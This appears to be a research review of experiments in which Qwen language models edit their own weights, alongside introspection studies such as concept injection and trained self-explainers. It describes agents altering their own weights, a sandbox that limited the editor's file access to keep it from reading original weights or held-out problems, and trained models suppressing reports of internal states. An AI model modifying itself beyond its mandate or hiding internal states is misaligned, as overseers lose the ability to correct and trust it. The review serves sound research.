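The Qwen3.5 models also accept images, but the editor had tested its repair only on mathematics in text. Fan and colleagues tried the repaired copy on 100 problems from each of six image benchmarks, which covered tasks such as reading diagrams, detecting objects and clicking the right part of a screen.

| Benchmark | Undamaged | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
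| MathVista | 86% | 3% | 67% |
| MathVerse | 76% | 0% | 55% |
| MMStar | 73% | 4% | 60% |
| HallusionBench | 89% | 14% | 69% |
| POPE | 89% | 23% | 81% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 93% | 0% | 89% |

Overall accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, which is 83 per cent of the undamaged model's score. This rules out an edit that helped only on the practice problems. But the improvement is also expected, because text and images both pass through layer 30. Removing the large noise there should help with both, and the editor didn't need to know anything about how the model processes images to do it.

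### Two attempts to improve the healthy model

The 27B model's first session on its undamaged weights ended without an improvement. The model answered 61.7 per cent of the initial practice problems correctly and ran out of tokens on 35.2 per cent. In one unfinished answer, it repeated four sentences about writing out its final result until it reached the token limit.

The editor compared the hidden states at different points in this loop and found that they returned to nearly the same values every 32 tokens. Fan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in their own analysis. The period presumably matches the length of the repeated passage, which the editor could have measured from the text. The editor then took the difference between the looping answer and one finished answer, and removed half of that direction from ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems that the editor had picked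 but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, and the editor withdrew it.

A second session used a limit of 4,096 tokens, which made each test much faster. At this limit, 80.5 per cent of the initial answers ran out of tokens, and none of these were stuck in a loop. The editor first tried to weaken the direction that separated finished from unfinished answers in layers 56 and 48, where the difference was large. These edits mostly made the results worse, so it moved to layer 8. It estimated the direction again from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5 per cent of it from the layer's two output matrices.

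The edited model scored higher in three tests, by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 percentage points. The tests weren't independent, because each included the problems from the one before. On the 39 distinct problems, accuracy rose from 22.4 to 29.6 per cent. On 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and the usual limit of 16,384 tokens, it rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

The held-out gain is barely statistically significant (p = 0.038 in a one-sided test for improvement). It is also weak evidence that the editor understood the direction it weakened. The editor chose layer 8 after repeated failures elsewhere, and the researchers don't report a control with a random direction, so the edit might have helped merely by disturbing an early layer slightly.

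### Eight sessions with a final check

Fan and colleagues then made testing easier and more reliable. The editor could now compare up to four edits with the original in a single forward pass. Before the editor decided whether to submit an edit, the harness now checked it once on 256 reserved problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

The experiment had eight sessions, which differed only in the random seed of the model's replies. In three sessions, every edit the model tried failed the model's own tests. In the other five, the model kept an edit for the final check.

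| Session | Edit | Gain in final check | Decision | Gain on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | Submit | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Subtract one direction five times over in layer 63 | 6.6 | Submit | 4.0 |
| 5 | Raise the log decay rate by 0.5 in layer 62 | 0.2 | Withdraw | |
| 6 | Lower the log decay rate by 0.5 in 9 layers | 0.2 | Withdraw | |
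| 8 | Raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | Submit | 6.6 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be luck (p < 0.00001 for each), even allowing for the number of sessions. The gain in session 1 may well be zero. The final check gave the same result for sessions 1 and 8, so it was too noisy to distinguish a good edit from a useless one. It also used a lower token limit than the held-out test.

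Direction removal multiplies what a matrix writes along u by (1 − α), so α = 1 removes it completely. In session 2 the editor used α = 5, which gives −4, so layer 63 wrote four times as much along u as before, but in the opposite direction. Layer 63 is the model's last layer, so such an edit can change the probabilities of particular next tokens quite directly. The editor had measured u from its finished and unfinished answers, which makes this the clearest case in which information from its own activations led to a sizeable gain.

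The best edit needed much less information. Most of the model's layers use linear attention, which keeps a running memory of earlier tokens and lets it fade. The fraction of the memory that survives this fading from one token to the next is

r = exp(−A · ln(1 + e<sup>a + b</sup>))

where a depends on the current token, b is the time-step bias, and A is fixed by the log decay rate. If A is 0.1 and a + b is 0, then r is 0.933 and half of the memory remains after ten tokens. Raising b by 0.5 lowers r to 0.907, leaving 38 per cent after ten tokens. According to the editor, faster fading kept long reasoning from getting stuck.

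That explanation is plausible but unproven. Yao lowered the same bias by 0.3, which makes the memory fade more slowly, as part of a larger edit to a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights. Yao reports that this helped break repetitive loops. The two models may need different changes, but faster fading can't be a general cure for loops. An agent could also have found the edit in session 8 by trying a few values of one setting, without measuring anything inside the network.

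### More finished answers at the same accuracy

The held-out results make it possible to separate better reasoning from better stopping.

| Version of the 27B model | Ran out of tokens | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86% |
| Edit from session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Edit from session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, doesn't change. The additional finished answers may have been to harder problems, so this column could hide a slight improvement in reasoning. But both edits mainly made the model finish its answers more often.

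Ending loops can account for only a small part of the gain. In the original model, 5.6 per cent of answers met the researchers' definition of a loop. These were about a sixth of the answers that ran out of tokens, and the rest were too long but didn't repeat themselves so clearly. With a higher token limit, the original model would presumably finish many of those, and the gain would shrink. Fan and colleagues don't report a test at a higher limit.

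They also do not compare the edits with simpler ways of making a model stop. Yao compared a weight edit with budget forcing on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights. In budget forcing, the software ends the model's thinking shortly before the token limit and has it answer. On MATH-500 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the original model scored 60.0 per cent, the edited model 66.2 per cent, and budget forcing 80.2 per cent, though the edited model used fewer than half as many tokens as budget forcing. On the easier GSM8K problems with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the edited model was also slightly more accurate, scoring 87.9 per cent against 83.6 per cent for budget forcing.

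### Starting again from the original weights

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and a newly submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the edits did not build on each other. The editor also learned nothing from earlier sessions. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of "the model in use" only rises over the eight sessions. The three submitted edits happened to come in increasing order of quality, which would occur one time in six by chance.

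*Recursive Self-Editing* tests the cumulative version over five rounds, starting with Qwen3.8-27B. In each round, the current model ran eight separate editing sessions. The software then tested the edit from each session on 500 problems that the editor couldn't see, and merged the best one into the weights if it improved the score. The resulting model was the editor in the next round.

Accuracy on those 500 problems rose from 73.95 to 76.45 per cent. The first four rounds added 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points, and the fifth added nothing. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the software used the same problems to choose the best of eight edits. With four answers per problem, the gain of 0.1 points was only two more correct answers out of 2,000.

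On a separate set of 500 problems, which gives a fairer measure, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. A gain of 1.45 points could easily be chance. The 95 per cent interval for Fan and colleagues' session 1 reached about 1.4 points either side of the estimate, and that test had nearly as many problems and twice as many answers per problem. The experiment shows that an edited model can keep writing edits that pass a test, but it is weak evidence that the improvements accumulate.

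### Whether the ability emerges with scale

Fan and colleagues also claim that self-rewriting "emerges with scale", because only the 27B model succeeded. The table shows the sessions in which all four sizes had the same token limit.

| | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own weights** | | | | |
| Code runs with errors | 90% | 12% | 37% | 25% |
| Paired tests | 0 | 17 | 18 | 5 |
| Hidden-state reads | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
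| Result | No edit | Withdrew | Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | Withdrew |
| **Damaged copy** | | | | |
| Code runs with errors | 99% | 63% | 31% | 8% |
| Paired tests | 0 | 12 | 17 | 9 |
| Hidden-state reads | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Accuracy after repair | No edit | 0% | 0% | 33% |

None of the four models improved its healthy weights under these conditions. The 27B model succeeded later, with the lower token limit or the final check, but the smaller models had neither. The repair task gives a fairer comparison of the models, but each model attempted it only once.

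One session is not enough to show that a model can't do something. The 27B model significantly improved its healthy weights in 3 of 12 sessions, excluding one that the researchers stopped early. The 12 sessions are the ten described above and two under a trial version of the later rules, neither of which produced an edit. If the 9B model had the same success rate, it would still fail in three out of four sessions.

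The smaller models' failures are more informative. The 2B model wrote that it was a text model without weights to change, and never managed to run a test. The 4B model made guesses such as halving the number of query heads in its linear-attention layers. Every edited version it tested scored zero, against 40 to 50 per cent for the original, but it kept adding edits until it had changed 240 tensors, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It then submitted an edit that destroyed its ability to answer.

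In the repair task, the 9B model's code printed the spread of the weights in every MLP output matrix. The spread in the damaged matrix was about eight times that of any other, which was enough to identify it, but the model didn't comment on it. The model lacked the ability to notice and use evidence, a general agent skill that has little to do with self-knowledge.

This skill probably improves with size within a family of models. But training improves it too, so a later model with 9 billion weights might do what this 27B model did. The evidence covers only these four models in these sessions, so it doesn't establish a threshold between 9 and 27 billion weights.

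### Controls, and the missing editor

The study's main measurements have some careful controls. Fan and colleagues wrote down the question, the problems and the statistical test for the 490-problem evaluation before running it. When they later removed eight problems that were reworded practice problems, the small gain from the first set of rules remained significant (p = 0.045). For the three submitted edits from the later sessions, they retested problems that only the edited model had solved in two earlier runs, using 16 new random seeds. The edited model kept its advantage on 18 of 20. They also report the sessions in which the model failed.

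In the first set of sessions, the editor's code could read other files on the machine, which could have let it find the original weights or the record of the damage. The researchers therefore checked all 573 code runs in the nine sessions they analysed, and none had opened a weight file, a damage record or a held-out problem. In the later sessions, they restricted the editor's Python code to its own working folder.

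The most important missing control is a session in which another model of similar ability works on the 27B model's checkpoint with the same tools and limits. Comparing the four model sizes doesn't provide this control, because each model worked on its own weights, so the editor and the target changed together. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of privileged access.

The details of the experiment give some reason to doubt that the editor used direct access to its own workings. It found the corrupted matrix from a ratio that any program could compute, and the layer-8 and layer-63 directions from recorded activations, which would look the same to another editor. It also made mistakes that direct knowledge of its own workings might have prevented, such as suspecting the early layers and editing 19 healthy matrices. Familiarity could still have given it a small advantage, for instance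 in interpreting the copy's written reasoning.

### A program without a language model

Yao asks whether the editor needs to be a language model. His fixed program starts with the two earlier ratios, which compare a matrix's largest weight and longest row with its median ones. It divides each ratio by its median across all matrices and uses the larger result as the matrix's anomaly score. If the highest score exceeds 4, the program caps the large weights in that matrix, rescales unusually long rows and tests the result. If the network is still unhealthy, it compares activations and chooses among three other kinds of edit.

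This rule would probably have found the fault that Fan and colleagues planted. The damaged matrix had a ratio of 1,397, and no other output matrix exceeded 162.3. If the remaining matrices are similar, its anomaly score would be at least 1,397 / 162.3 = 8.6, more than twice the threshold. Yao didn't run the program on that checkpoint, but he damaged one layer of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The program found the corrupted matrix among 254 and restored fluent text in 2.67 seconds.

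He also compared the program with a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, that chose among the same editing tools. Both tried to repair a vision model with 87 million weights, and each of six faults appeared three times. The table gives the vision model's accuracy after each attempted repair.

| Fault | Language model with tools | Yao's program |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits in one matrix | 98.2% | 98.2% |
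| Enlarged rows in one matrix | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Images obscured by frost | 38.5% | 45.1% |
| 65% of weights removed | 4.0% | 51.0% |
| Flipped bits and frost | 38.5% | 44.4% |
| Hidden trigger planted in the network | 42.5% | 42.5% |

The program chose the right sequence of tools in 15 of 18 trials (83.3 per cent), and the language model did so in 6 (33.3 per cent). The language model's six successes were all on the first two faults, which most resemble the damage in the self-repair experiment, and on those it did as well as the program. It did worse when the fault wasn't a few oversized weights or when the repair took two steps.

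The comparison favours the program in some respects. Yao designed its rules, its tools and the set of faults, and the program could select a remedy for all but one of the faults. Trying every tool also succeeded in 15 trials, although it took about seven times as long. The language model could apply at most two tools, while Fan and colleagues' editor had up to 160 turns to form and revise ideas. In another comparison, 27B agents wrote their own code to repair two simple faults. They had only three turns each and repaired 7 of 10 networks, while the program repaired all 10.

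Yao cites the five withdrawals in Fan and colleagues' eight sessions as a sign that language-model editors are brittle. That seems unfair, since an editor should withdraw when its tests show no benefit, and his own program does the same. His results do show that a language model is unnecessary for a fault with a known signature. He accepts that leading models may still help form hypotheses that his list of edits doesn't cover.

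### A limit on edits to one layer

Yao also proves a limit on what an edit to a single layer can achieve while all earlier layers stay fixed. Let Φ be a table with one row for each input and one column for each number the layer receives. Let Y* contain the outputs one would like the layer to produce. The layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds offsets b, and an edit changes these by ΔW and Δb. The smallest possible squared error is

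min ‖Φ(W + ΔW)ᵀ + **1**(b + Δb)ᵀ − Y*‖² = ‖(I − Π)Y*‖²

where **1** is a column of ones, the minimum is over all possible ΔW and Δb, and Π keeps only the part of Y* that one can build by adding multiples of the columns of Φ and a constant. An edit can reweight the information that reaches the layer, but whatever the earlier layers failed to compute remains as error.

Take a layer that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1. Suppose it should output their product, which is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The layer can produce only w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Over the four possible inputs, the total squared error is

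4(w₁² + w₂² + b² + 1)

The error is smallest when all three numbers are zero, and even then it is 4. The best possible edit therefore makes the layer output zero for every input, which is useless. If an earlier layer supplied the product x₁x₂ as a third input, an edit could pass it on and the error would be zero.

Yao tested a version of this with images in which the correct answer depended on a product of three separate patches. In a network that processes patches locally and adds up the results, one-layer edits reached 49 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, while ordinary training reached 100 per cent. In a vision transformer, whose attention layers already combine distant patches, a one-layer edit reached 100 per cent.

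The limit applies to the output of the edited layer, not the model's final answer. The effect of an edit to layer 8 passes through 55 more layers, which can change it in ways the formula doesn't cover. The limit also doesn't apply directly to the edit from session 8, which changed 48 layers at once. The limit best fits the edit to layer 63, because only the final normalisation and the output layer come after it.

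The same difficulty appears when a model needs new knowledge. Yao tried to teach Qwen3-8B facts about 16 new entities. The model answered none of the reworded questions correctly after a one-layer edit, but answered 43.8 per cent correctly with a LoRA adapter trained with gradients. Fan and colleagues' editor had an easier task, because the model it edited already gave the right result in most of the answers it finished and mainly needed to finish more of them.

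## Introspection experiments and how they differ from studying a copy

Fan and colleagues' sessions could not show whether using the same model as editor and target helped. Introspection experiments address this question more directly, because the model has to report on its own running state without tools. In these experiments, models can sometimes tell that a researcher has altered their activations, but they often can't identify the change. Models can also learn to explain their own internals better than some other models can explain them, although in one of the main tests a model closely related to the target did equally well.

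### What counts as introspection

Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) defines introspection as "privileged, causal self-consistency". A model's account of itself is self-consistent if it accurately describes the model's behaviour or internal workings. It is causal if changing the model also changes the account and, ideally, changing the account also changes the model. Suppose a model that diagnoses patients tends to agree with whatever the user suggests. A self-consistent account would include this tendency. If further training removed the tendency, a causal account would no longer include it.

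The account is privileged if the model has privileged access to itself, which the definition turns into a comparison of accuracy. Write A(E → T) for the accuracy with which an explainer E describes a target T. Model M₁ has privileged access to itself if

A(M₁ → M₁) > A(M₂ → M₁)

when both explainers have the same amount of training and computation, and both can see M₁'s inputs and outputs. Without this condition, M₁ could run itself, observe the result and describe it. M₂ could do the same by running M₁, so such a description would not be privileged.

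A model that studies a copy of itself can easily meet the first two parts of the definition. When Fan and colleagues' editor measured the damaged matrix, the result was accurate and would have been different if the weights had been different. It is unclear whether such a model also has privileged access.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds two requirements about how the model produces its report. The model must not infer its state from its own earlier output, and it must represent something about the state before reporting it. If a researcher stimulates the model so that it says "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word, it may not have recognized the state beforehand.

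Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that accurate reports alone can never establish this last requirement. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state exceeds a certain size would detect many alterations, but nobody would call it introspection. They therefore want evidence about the mechanism as well as accurate reports.

### Concept injection

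Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, does this with a method called concept injection. To get a vector for the concept "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. If v is the resulting vector and α the strength of the injection, the hidden state h becomes

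h′ = h + αv

For a toy model with h = (2, 0, 1), v = (1, 1, 0) and α = 4, the new state h + αv is (6, 4, 1). This is ordinary steering, done by the researcher rather than the model.

Researchers told the model in a prompt that they could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because the injection could have made the model say "bread", for example, and the model could then have inferred the injection from its own text.

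Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models at the time, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was made at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

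The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. The model also described how the injected thoughts felt, but Lindsey could not check those descriptions with this experiment.

Another of his experiments shows that a model can use its earlier internal state even when it isn't asked about that state directly. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply. When asked about it, Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the altered activations must have caused the difference. The model had never chosen the word, so its second answer was wrong.

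### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table shows each model's highest rate across the layers where they injected the vectors.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
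| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The detection rates exclude incoherent replies, which became common at high injection strengths. The peak for Qwen is also uncertain, because a later comparison in the same paper gives rates of 19.0 to 36.6 per cent for ordinary injection at most layers. There were no false alarms, which is encouraging, but few trials were run without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 per cent after none in 30 trials, or about 6 per cent after none in 50.

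When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Both models' wrong answers were usually common, concrete things rather than concepts related to the injected one. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, they should have made related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread".

Further experiments separated detection from naming. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept, so that the model could read the answer in the conversation. At the layer where this helped Qwen most, correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. The largest rise in detection was smaller, from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent. In another, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected it almost as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later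 layers. Correct names also appeared later in the replies than wrong ones. These results suggest that the model first detects something unusual, and that continued injection then makes it more likely to produce the right word.

Some of the detections may not be introspection. At many layers, Qwen with an injected thought was just as likely to say that the researcher had injected a thought into another model, about which it had no information, as into itself. At one of the better settings, it also claimed to feel its hands in 29 per cent of trials, and it said yes in 16.3 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its rate of detecting real injections at the same setting, so a greater tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect.

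In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the difference in detection rates between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access. They later noticed that the prompt about another model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in a prompt of similar length, its detection rate fell to about the same level. A shorter question about another model restored part of the difference, but they are now less confident in the original claim.

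### The mechanism in Gemma 3

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. They found features, which they called gates, that promote the answer "No". The gates are active in an ordinary run, so the model answers that it detects nothing. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which the researchers called evidence carriers. These suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

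They tested this explanation by intervening on the gates. When they set the most important gates in injected runs back to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The gates therefore contribute to the model's reports of injection.

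The ability also depends on training. The base model, before any chat training, reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In another model family, which has a published checkpoint from each training stage, accurate detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

A trained model may also be able to detect more than it reports. Many chat models learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a single vector, always added at one layer, that raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts not used in training and produced no false alarms.

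This is good evidence that an injection doesn't simply push the model towards "yes". It also shows that the lack of a report is weak evidence that nothing happened, because training can suppress the report without removing the underlying information.

### Injected thoughts and unusual prompts

In the usual experiment, the model's state is unusual in every trial with an injection and normal in every trial without one. A model that only detects whether its state is unusual would therefore get the same score as one that detects injections. To distinguish the two, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Such a prompt makes the model's state unusual through text alone.

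Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's result when every trial was either normal or injected. But when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they frequently called the obsession prompts injections. Neither answer describes those trials well, so this isn't necessarily a failure. A fairer test added the option of answering that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened.

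Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence accurately while reporting a concept injected over the same words, so models can sometimes distinguish an injected concept from the text. However, a model could name the concept without working out where it came from, because the injection made it more likely to say the word.

Singh and colleagues found a more basic problem in experiments where a model learns to predict labels calculated from its own activations. In one experiment, the labels described whether a model relied more on its stored knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt. Llama 3 70B predicted one set of labels with an accuracy of 0.46. A simple classifier scored 0.50 using only the embeddings of two words from the prompt and none of the model's later activations. The model therefore didn't need access to its own state to reach its score.

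### Models trained to explain themselves

A more direct test of privileged access compares a model's explanations of itself with another model's explanations of it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several explainer models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B. They took the features from sparse autoencoders and placed each feature's direction in the explainer's input, where a word's embedding would normally go. The explainer then had to write a description such as "city names".

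They tested the explainers on features held out of training and on ordinary activations, which training did not include. A language model graded the feature descriptions against existing labels. For ordinary activations, another model used the description to predict how strongly a direction v would activate on each word of a text. The actual activation is the inner product ⟨h<sub>t</sub>, v⟩, where h<sub>t</sub> is the hidden state at word t, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For example, if a direction activates on "Paris" but not on "is" or "large", a description gets a high score if the model uses it to predict that pattern.

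| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Grade on unseen features (0 to 100) | Correlation on ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with prior alignment | 74.1 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without prior alignment | 63.9 | 0.13 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.39 |

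Llama 3.1 explained itself better than Qwen or its own larger relative explained it, especially on ordinary activations. But Llama 3 8B, its earlier version, explained it just as well, so by Belinda Li's definition Llama 3.1 had no privileged access compared with Llama 3. The advantage came from having internal representations similar to the target's, which a related model can also have.

The results for the 70B model support this. Its hidden states differ in size from the target's, so the researchers had to translate the target's vectors into its format. Its scores rose considerably when they first trained the translation to match the two models' activations. They don't report doing the same for Qwen, so some of Qwen's disadvantage may come from the difference in format.

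Li and colleagues also trained explainer models to predict how changes would affect Qwen3 8B. In one task, the researchers replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicted the new answer. In the other, Qwen saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicted the effect of removing the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was correct.

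| Explainer of Qwen3 8B | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The hint task is the strongest evidence here that being the same model helps. The explainer received only text, so Llama had no unfamiliar vectors to interpret, yet Qwen did 25 percentage points better when the target was Qwen. Qwen did worse than Llama when the target was a Llama model, so its advantage isn't just a matter of being better at explaining models in general. However, the researchers don't report results for a close relative of Qwen on this task, so the advantage could again come from similarity to the target rather than from being the same model.

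The trained Qwen may have predicted its answers by working out what it would say. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility for an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models could. A model that predicts itself this way has an advantage because it already computes nearly the function it has to predict, so it doesn't need to observe its own computation.

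An agent with a copy of Qwen could run the copy once with the hint and once without, then compare the answers, so it wouldn't need to predict the hint's effect. This takes two forward passes and, if the settings are fixed, gives the correct result every time.

### Adapters that describe activations

A model can also describe its recorded activations with the help of a small adapter. Li and colleagues trained one version of the Llama 3.1 8B explainer with a LoRA adapter instead of changing all of its weights. It did as well as the fully fine-tuned version, scoring 76.0 on unseen features and 0.51 on ordinary activations.

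Without training, the same model does much worse on unseen features. In the SelfIE method, a researcher inserts the vector and asks the model to define it. The results are sensitive to the vector's size, so Li and colleagues tried five sizes and kept the best description each time. Even then the model scored only 40.1 on unseen features, though it reached 0.43 on ordinary activations, more than twice the trained Qwen explainer's score.

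This approach combines parts of introspection and tool use. A tool has to record the vector, which can come from a copy, so another researcher can repeat the measurement. The model then processes the vector through its own layers, much as it would process its own hidden state, instead of having to read the numbers as text. This is the clearest way an agent studying itself could benefit from sharing representations with the target.

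The resources required depend mainly on the training data. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or about 32,000 across the 31 layers in the study, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final grade, while Qwen reached only 35 per cent of its own. An agent can use a published adapter without training anything, but it must still test the adapter's descriptions, which may repeat errors in the training labels.

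Adapters can also describe changes to weights. Li and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who trained an adapter to describe how fine-tuning had changed a model. This method would suit an agent that has both an earlier and a later checkpoint of itself.

### How the approaches compare

The approaches differ in what the model reads and in how anyone can check the result.

| | Introspection | Adapter | Studying a copy with code |
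|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Its current internal state | Recorded activation vectors | Stored weights and activations from new runs |
| What an outsider can repeat | The reply, but not an independent measurement of the state | The recording and the description | The measurements |
| How to catch errors | Change the state and see whether the report changes | Test the description on new texts | Rerun the code and test the edit |
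| Main cost | One reply | Training data, then one reply per vector | Hardware and many runs of the copy |
| Main way to distort the result | Training or prompts that change what the model reports | Bad labels or poorly chosen vectors | Poorly chosen tests or a false interpretation |

Concept injection is the clearest example of a change that an agent would miss by studying a copy. In the toy example, the injection changed the running model's state from (2, 0, 1) to (6, 4, 1). If the agent gave its copy the same conversation, the copy would compute (2, 0, 1), because the injection is in neither the text nor the weights. The agent would conclude from the copy that nothing had happened, though it might report something unusual if it introspected.

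If the server had also saved the running model's activations, the agent could subtract the copy's state from them. The difference would be (4, 4, 0), which is the injected vector multiplied by its strength. The agent could then compare this difference with vectors for known concepts. This comparison would be far more informative than an introspective report, which is usually wrong about the concept, but it requires access to recordings from the live server.

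Studying a copy works better than introspection for questions about the weights. The injection experiments show only that a model can sometimes detect an unusual activation pattern. A fault in the weights would be present in every run, so the model would have no normal state to compare it with. In Fan and colleagues' repair task, the editor could find the damaged matrix by comparing it with others in the file.

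An introspective reply takes about as long as any other reply, while Fan and colleagues' sessions took hours. But checking whether introspective replies are reliable can take many trials. Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen in their first experiment alone. Introspection is therefore most useful as a quick warning, which a measurement can then confirm.

Training can distort both kinds of self-report, but a report based on measurements is easier to check. If a model has learned to deny unusual states, its introspective denial includes no measurement that an observer could repeat. If the same model studies a copy, it might choose tests that miss the problem or describe the results misleadingly, but another researcher could still rerun the code and run different tests on the same file. Macar and colleagues recommend treating a model's reports of detection as an additional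 signal, not as an authority, where safety is at stake.

### The editor-swap test

An editor-swap test would supply the control missing from Fan and colleagues' study by having a different model of similar ability work on the same checkpoint under the same conditions. If that model did just as well, tool-based self-inspection would give no privileged access on that task.

Testing both editors on only one checkpoint would leave a problem, because one might simply be the better programmer. The solution is to have each editor work on both models' weights. Let S<sub>AB</sub> be the average improvement when editor A works on model B's weights, and define the other scores in the same way. The advantage of working on one's own weights is

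P = ½ (S<sub>AA</sub> + S<sub>BB</sub> − S<sub>AB</sub> − S<sub>BA</sub>)

Suppose editor A improves its own weights by 5 points and B's by 3, while editor B improves A's weights by 4 points and its own by 2. On A's weights alone, A appears to have a 1-point advantage. But P = ½ (5 + 2 − 3 − 4) = 0. Editor A is 1 point better than B on both sets of weights, and both editors improve A's weights by 2 points more than B's. These two differences account for all four scores, so neither editor benefits from being the same model as its target. The formula assumes that an editor's general skill adds the same amount to its score on both targets, which is reasonable only if the targets are similar.

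The result would also depend on the choice of the second editor. In Li and colleagues' feature experiment, a comparison with Qwen suggested privileged access, while a comparison with Llama 3 did not. A good test would therefore include a close relative and a model from another family. Fan and colleagues told the model that the weights were its own, which might affect its effort or guesses. To test for this, some editors should be told that another model's weights are their own, and others should work on their own weights without knowing it.

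The test would need many sessions because results vary between them. If one editor succeeded in 25 per cent of sessions, as Fan and colleagues' 27B model did on its healthy weights, and another in 50 per cent, researchers would need about 58 sessions with each editor to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At 2.5 to 3.5 hours per session, that is roughly 150 to 200 hours for each editor on one checkpoint. Researchers could save time by asking the editors to predict the effects of many small edits before running them, since each session would then provide many scores.

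### Whether being the same model could help

Tool-based self-inspection arguably can't give privileged access, because any editor can make the same measurements. If an editor runs code c on a file of weights W, the output c(W) depends only on the file and the code, not on which editor runs it.

The argument shows that both editors can obtain the same evidence, but they may not look for it or interpret it in the same way. An editor with weights θ uses them both to choose c and to draw a conclusion f<sub>θ</sub>(c(W)) from the output. If the editor and the target are the same model, θ equals W, so the target's weights affect both the measurements and how the editor interprets them.

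A model may still have a practical advantage in explaining itself. If it explains a feature using concepts similar to those it used to produce it, it could think of better texts to test or recognise a likely cause sooner. Li expects privileged access to hold for many kinds of self-explanation, partly because another explainer has to learn how the target represents things. The results on feature descriptions and hints give this some support.

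That support is weaker for an agent that works through code. In the feature experiments, the researchers put vectors directly into the explainer's input, so it could process them with its own layers. An agent that prints a vector's 5,120 numbers receives them as digits, and having internal representations similar to the copy's may not help it understand them. An adapter would remove this obstacle, though Llama 3's results suggest a close relative might benefit just as much.

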